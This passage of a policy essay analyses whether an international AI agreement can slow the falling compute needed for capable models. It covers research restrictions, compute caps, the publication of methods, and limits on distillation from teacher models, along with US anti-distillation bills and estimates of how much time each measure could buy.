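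Figures for a company's total spending and chip purchases are available early and fairly easy to verify, but it is harder to determine what the company used the chips for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, so they need a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, and they note that the simplest rule would be to count everything a company does. A treaty could use that rule if its only purpose were to decide whose models to test, because there would be no need to separate safety research from other work.

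However, developer-based rules miss small, unknown developers. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price for compute, distilling DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student would cost about $12,000, including the worked solutions. Any size limit low enough to cover a group with that budget would also cover most university departments and many hobbyists. Any group with an open-weight teacher and an open base model could repeat the distillation without its accounts or chip purchases attracting attention.

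## Can an agreement slow the drift itself?

An agreement will miss some small developers no matter how it classifies models, and those developers can do more harm as the compute needed to train a capable model falls. Negotiators could try to slow that fall by limiting the spread of new training methods or access to the strong models that developers use as teachers.

### Restrictions on research

MIRI's draft takes the first approach. Scher and colleagues grant that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on compute alone would let capabilities keep rising through better algorithms. They worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as the steady fall in required compute. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut required compute by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at 3× a year. Another such invention could arrive with little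 warning.

The draft restricts research into methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and into ways of training outside monitored facilities. It also restricts research into better chip manufacturing and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would class each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, and researchers could continue controlled activities under monitoring. Governments would have to stop prohibited research within their borders, including funding, teaching or publication of it. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

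The draft's list of approved techniques extends these limits to monitored runs, and inspectors would check the training code for those runs in advance. "Techniques" here covers architectures, optimizers, reinforcement learning, and the selection and generation of data. The list is meant to confine these runs to methods that existed before the agreement, so an inspector who found a new one would have evidence of illegal research.

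Even perfect enforcement wouldn't stop the drift immediately, because many developers don't yet use the best existing methods. The compute they need would keep falling until they caught up. Companies' secret methods make the drift harder to manage, because adding one to the list of permitted methods would reveal it to competitors, while leaving it off would stop its owner from using it in monitored runs.

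### How much compute inventions need

Researchers need compute for their experiments, so negotiators might hope that limits on chips would slow research without a ban on ideas. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, tested this on past innovations in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). The paper lists 36 pretraining innovations used in the leading open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett estimated the compute and hardware speed used in the original experiments for each innovation, then counted how many innovations would have fitted under various caps.

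Even very strict caps would have allowed about half of the 36 innovations, whether they limited total compute to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or limited researchers to eight H100 chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and researchers could check them without training a whole model.

The Transformer was one of the innovations that took less compute to develop. The models in the original paper together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and each was trained on one machine with eight chips. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored could do that much computation in about 40 minutes at the speed MIRI assumes. A cap that blocked half of all innovations could therefore still allow the most important one.

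Barnett's figures understate the compute the research took, because they leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. But researchers working under a cap would probably use their compute more carefully. The study covers only pretraining methods in open models, and companies may need more compute to develop their secret methods. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount used grew about 2.5× a year. If that trend continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a cap at that level might slow research. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and would probably have to be combined with legal restrictions.

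Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, expect more from a limit on the research compute of AI companies. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, independent auditors would check the figures, and research that improves capabilities would get no more than 15% of the total, down from 64% in their example. They roughly estimate that such a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. This is compatible with Barnett's findings, because he measured the compute that single published inventions required, while a leading company runs a great many experiments and also uses chips to run AI systems that assist its researchers. The cap would slow leading companies, but small developers could still use every published method.

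### Enforcing a ban on ideas

Scher and colleagues think a research ban could be verified because few people can advance frontier AI. They estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Interviewing 5,000 people twice a year would mean about 40 interviews every working day. Extending the interviews to the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would raise that to about 560 a day.

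Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary hardware would be much harder to notice. *The Closing Window* adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of classified research programmes, and its rivals could not then confirm that it had no secret AI project.

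A ban on publishing and teaching would also restrict scientific freedom, though there is some precedent for this. Since 1946, American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produces it. It remains unsettled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case over an article about the hydrogen bomb before the Supreme Court could rule. In 1975, biologists at a conference at Asilomar in California voluntarily agreed to rule out certain dangerous genetic experiments. AI is a harder case because private companies and universities around the world already have the expertise. General methods are also hard to separate from applications, because an optimizer invented for a medical model may work just as well for a chatbot.

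AI systems could undermine the ban even if every human obeyed it. *The Closing Window* warns that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI can automate research. The draft lets people keep running existing models, and Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to superintelligence. That judgement is now out of date, since METR's staff tentatively attribute most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to using AI in research. An agreement signed today would have to either restrict the most capable models or monitor how existing models are used and distinguish AI research from ordinary programming.

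### Publishing methods instead

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes nearly the opposite policy on methods in its Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, stress that the plan is not a prediction. American and Chinese auditors would work inside the data centres where companies develop AI. Companies would immediately publish almost all their algorithms, code and experiments, but keep model weights and much of the training data secret.

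Plan A still aims to slow algorithmic progress. A company that had to publish its inventions would gain less from them and so have less reason to race for new ones, although being first might still be worth something. Governments could spot a dangerous line of research early and agree to ban it. They would also steer companies towards progress from larger training runs and improvements that are hard to copy, such as large collections of reinforcement learning tasks.

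The AI Futures Project accepts that covert projects would learn a great deal. It guesses, very roughly, that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to them under full publication, 47% if researchers work inside a secure site but can come and go, and 14% if they can't leave. If the leaders' methods cut required compute tenfold a year, a covert project does no research of its own, and these percentages are shares on a log scale, the compute that project needs would fall a hundredfold in 3 years under full publication, 4.3 years in the middle case and 14 years under the strictest secrecy. The group still prefers publication because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than covert projects, and expects outside experts to catch mistakes that a small group of officials would miss.

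Anthropic's December disclosure, which made covert projects look easier, also weakens the case for publication. In the discussion that backslashN started, one user suggested that algorithmic advances may be easier to make than people thought. If so, Plan A would give covert projects free improvements faster. This inference is uncertain, since outsiders had overestimated how much compute Anthropic's models took.

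Immediate publication helps small developers catch up, so it is a poor fit for an agreement that depends on a fixed compute threshold. Plan A is less vulnerable to this because it relies on auditors in the data centres and on keeping monitored projects well ahead of hidden ones.

### Existing models as teachers

Leaving existing models in use makes MIRI's agreement much less of a burden on the public, but their outputs can still be used to train other models. Inspectors who confirm that a data centre is only running a model still don't know whether its users will train other models on the text it produces.

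DeepSeek's distillation of R1 would have been legal under the draft without notice to the authorities. Training the 32-billion-parameter student took at most 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The draft treats new training of an older model as a separate run, so the older model's original training wouldn't count toward the total. The compute that R1 used to write the worked solutions wouldn't count either, because writing text doesn't train a model. The total is therefore at most a quarter of the amount at which reporting begins, and the approved list of techniques doesn't apply at that level. Sixteen H100s could finish the training in less than two days at MIRI's assumed speed.

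Distillation from existing models mostly spreads capabilities those models already have. A student is usually weaker than a larger teacher, so if no dangerous model exists when the agreement starts, distillation alone is unlikely to produce one. Reinforcement learning or the use of several teachers might take a student somewhat further. The date of the agreement therefore matters, because each stronger model that appears beforehand raises the level that small students can reach with little compute.

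The owner of a closed model can limit its use, hide its reasoning or withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded. According to *The Closing Window*, the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit connection can transfer it in a little over two hours. Even if a developer shared the weights with only a few groups, it would be extremely difficult to verify that none of them had made another copy.

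### American action against unauthorised distillation

In 2026, the United States began to respond to unauthorised distillation, in which a company systematically collects outputs from a competitor's model without permission, often through false accounts. The debate has mostly been about competition with China. In July, Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic wanted tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were using the practice to close the gap quickly. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release of Kimi K3 that month made the issue more urgent.

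*How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado) explains that the White House memorandum NSTM-4 designated foreign distillation campaigns a national security threat. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously advanced H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of offenders and provide for sanctions and export controls. The bill still wasn't law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it to buy time in the race with China.

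*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by October, the government had not added any Chinese developer of open-weight models to its main export blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation. The executive branch also had not issued a comprehensive new policy on the practice. That month, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described another bipartisan bill, which would have NIST, the federal standards agency, develop guidance on countering foreign distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile introduced its own safeguards, which make it harder to extract its models' reasoning.

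Maldonado supports H.R. 8283 but wants Congress to amend it first. The bill defines extraction largely by violations of a company's terms of service, which vary between companies, change often and may prohibit harmless conduct. The government might also put organisations on the public list because of AI companies' accusations, without independent verification. Maldonado asks for explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing, and for an explanation of how the government's own AI development fits the rules. Maldonado thinks the law should target fraud and large-scale extraction, since distillation itself is a standard technique.

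### Would these measures serve a treaty with China?

These American measures are designed to keep foreign rivals from copying closed American models, but a treaty would have to cover dangerous student models regardless of who trained them. H.R. 8283 wouldn't apply to an American company that distilled its own most dangerous model. It also doesn't protect against the use of open-weight models as teachers. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that in September Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open-source models, which could make more of these teachers available.

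China would have little reason to accept these rules unchanged, because together with a ban on large training runs they would help preserve the American lead. Sanctions could also make it harder to agree on joint inspections, and China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) indicates that they were already causing friction in July. Maldonado suggests developing common norms with allies such as Britain and Japan, but those norms wouldn't bind China.

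The technical tools could be more useful to a treaty. Maldonado wants NIST to develop standards for detecting extraction, limiting abusive use and tracing who is responsible. An international body could apply the same standards to every closed model in a dangerous tier, American or Chinese. It would need evidence that both governments could examine, not just a complaint from a competitor. In return, China would get protection for its own closed models. Both countries would also benefit from preventing a danger Maldonado describes, where a distilled model keeps its teacher's capabilities but not the safeguards.

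### How much time could each approach buy?

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is 10^24. The compute required must then fall a hundredfold before a developer can build it below the threshold. If research restrictions halved the pace of that fall on a log scale, a yearly fall of 3× would become 1.7×, and one of 10× would become 3.2×. Restrictions on teacher models are treated here as removing a one-time saving in compute. The table shows how long the threshold would last.

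| Measure | Otherwise 3× a year | Otherwise 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 years | 2.0 years |
| Research restrictions halve the pace | 8.4 | 4.0 |
| Research restrictions cut the pace by a quarter | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| Teacher restrictions prevent a 3× saving | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Teacher restrictions prevent a 10× saving | 6.3 | 3.0 |

Research restrictions could gain the most time because they slow the fall in required compute every year. But halving the pace seems optimistic when important inventions need so little compute and AI systems already do part of the research. Cutting the pace by a quarter would gain about 17 months if required compute would otherwise fall 3× a year, or 8 months if it would fall 10×. A single secret invention with a gain as large as the Transformer's estimated 7.2× would more than cancel that delay, since it equals 22 months of progress at 3× a year or 10 months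 at 10×.

Preventing a threefold saving from distillation would delay the drift by a year if efficiency improves 3× a year, or by nearly six months if it improves 10× a year. Nobody has measured how much compute teacher-written reasoning saves, so the savings in the table are only examples. A developer could also switch to an open-weight teacher, and the best of those are months behind closed models. Restricting closed models alone would therefore probably delay the drift by a few months at most.

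Restrictions on teachers would be more valuable for dangerous models that nobody has released yet. If an agreement banned releasing the weights of any model that tests placed in a dangerous tier, small developers couldn't download it to use as a teacher. The ban would have to apply before the model's first release, and the owner would need to protect the weights from theft.
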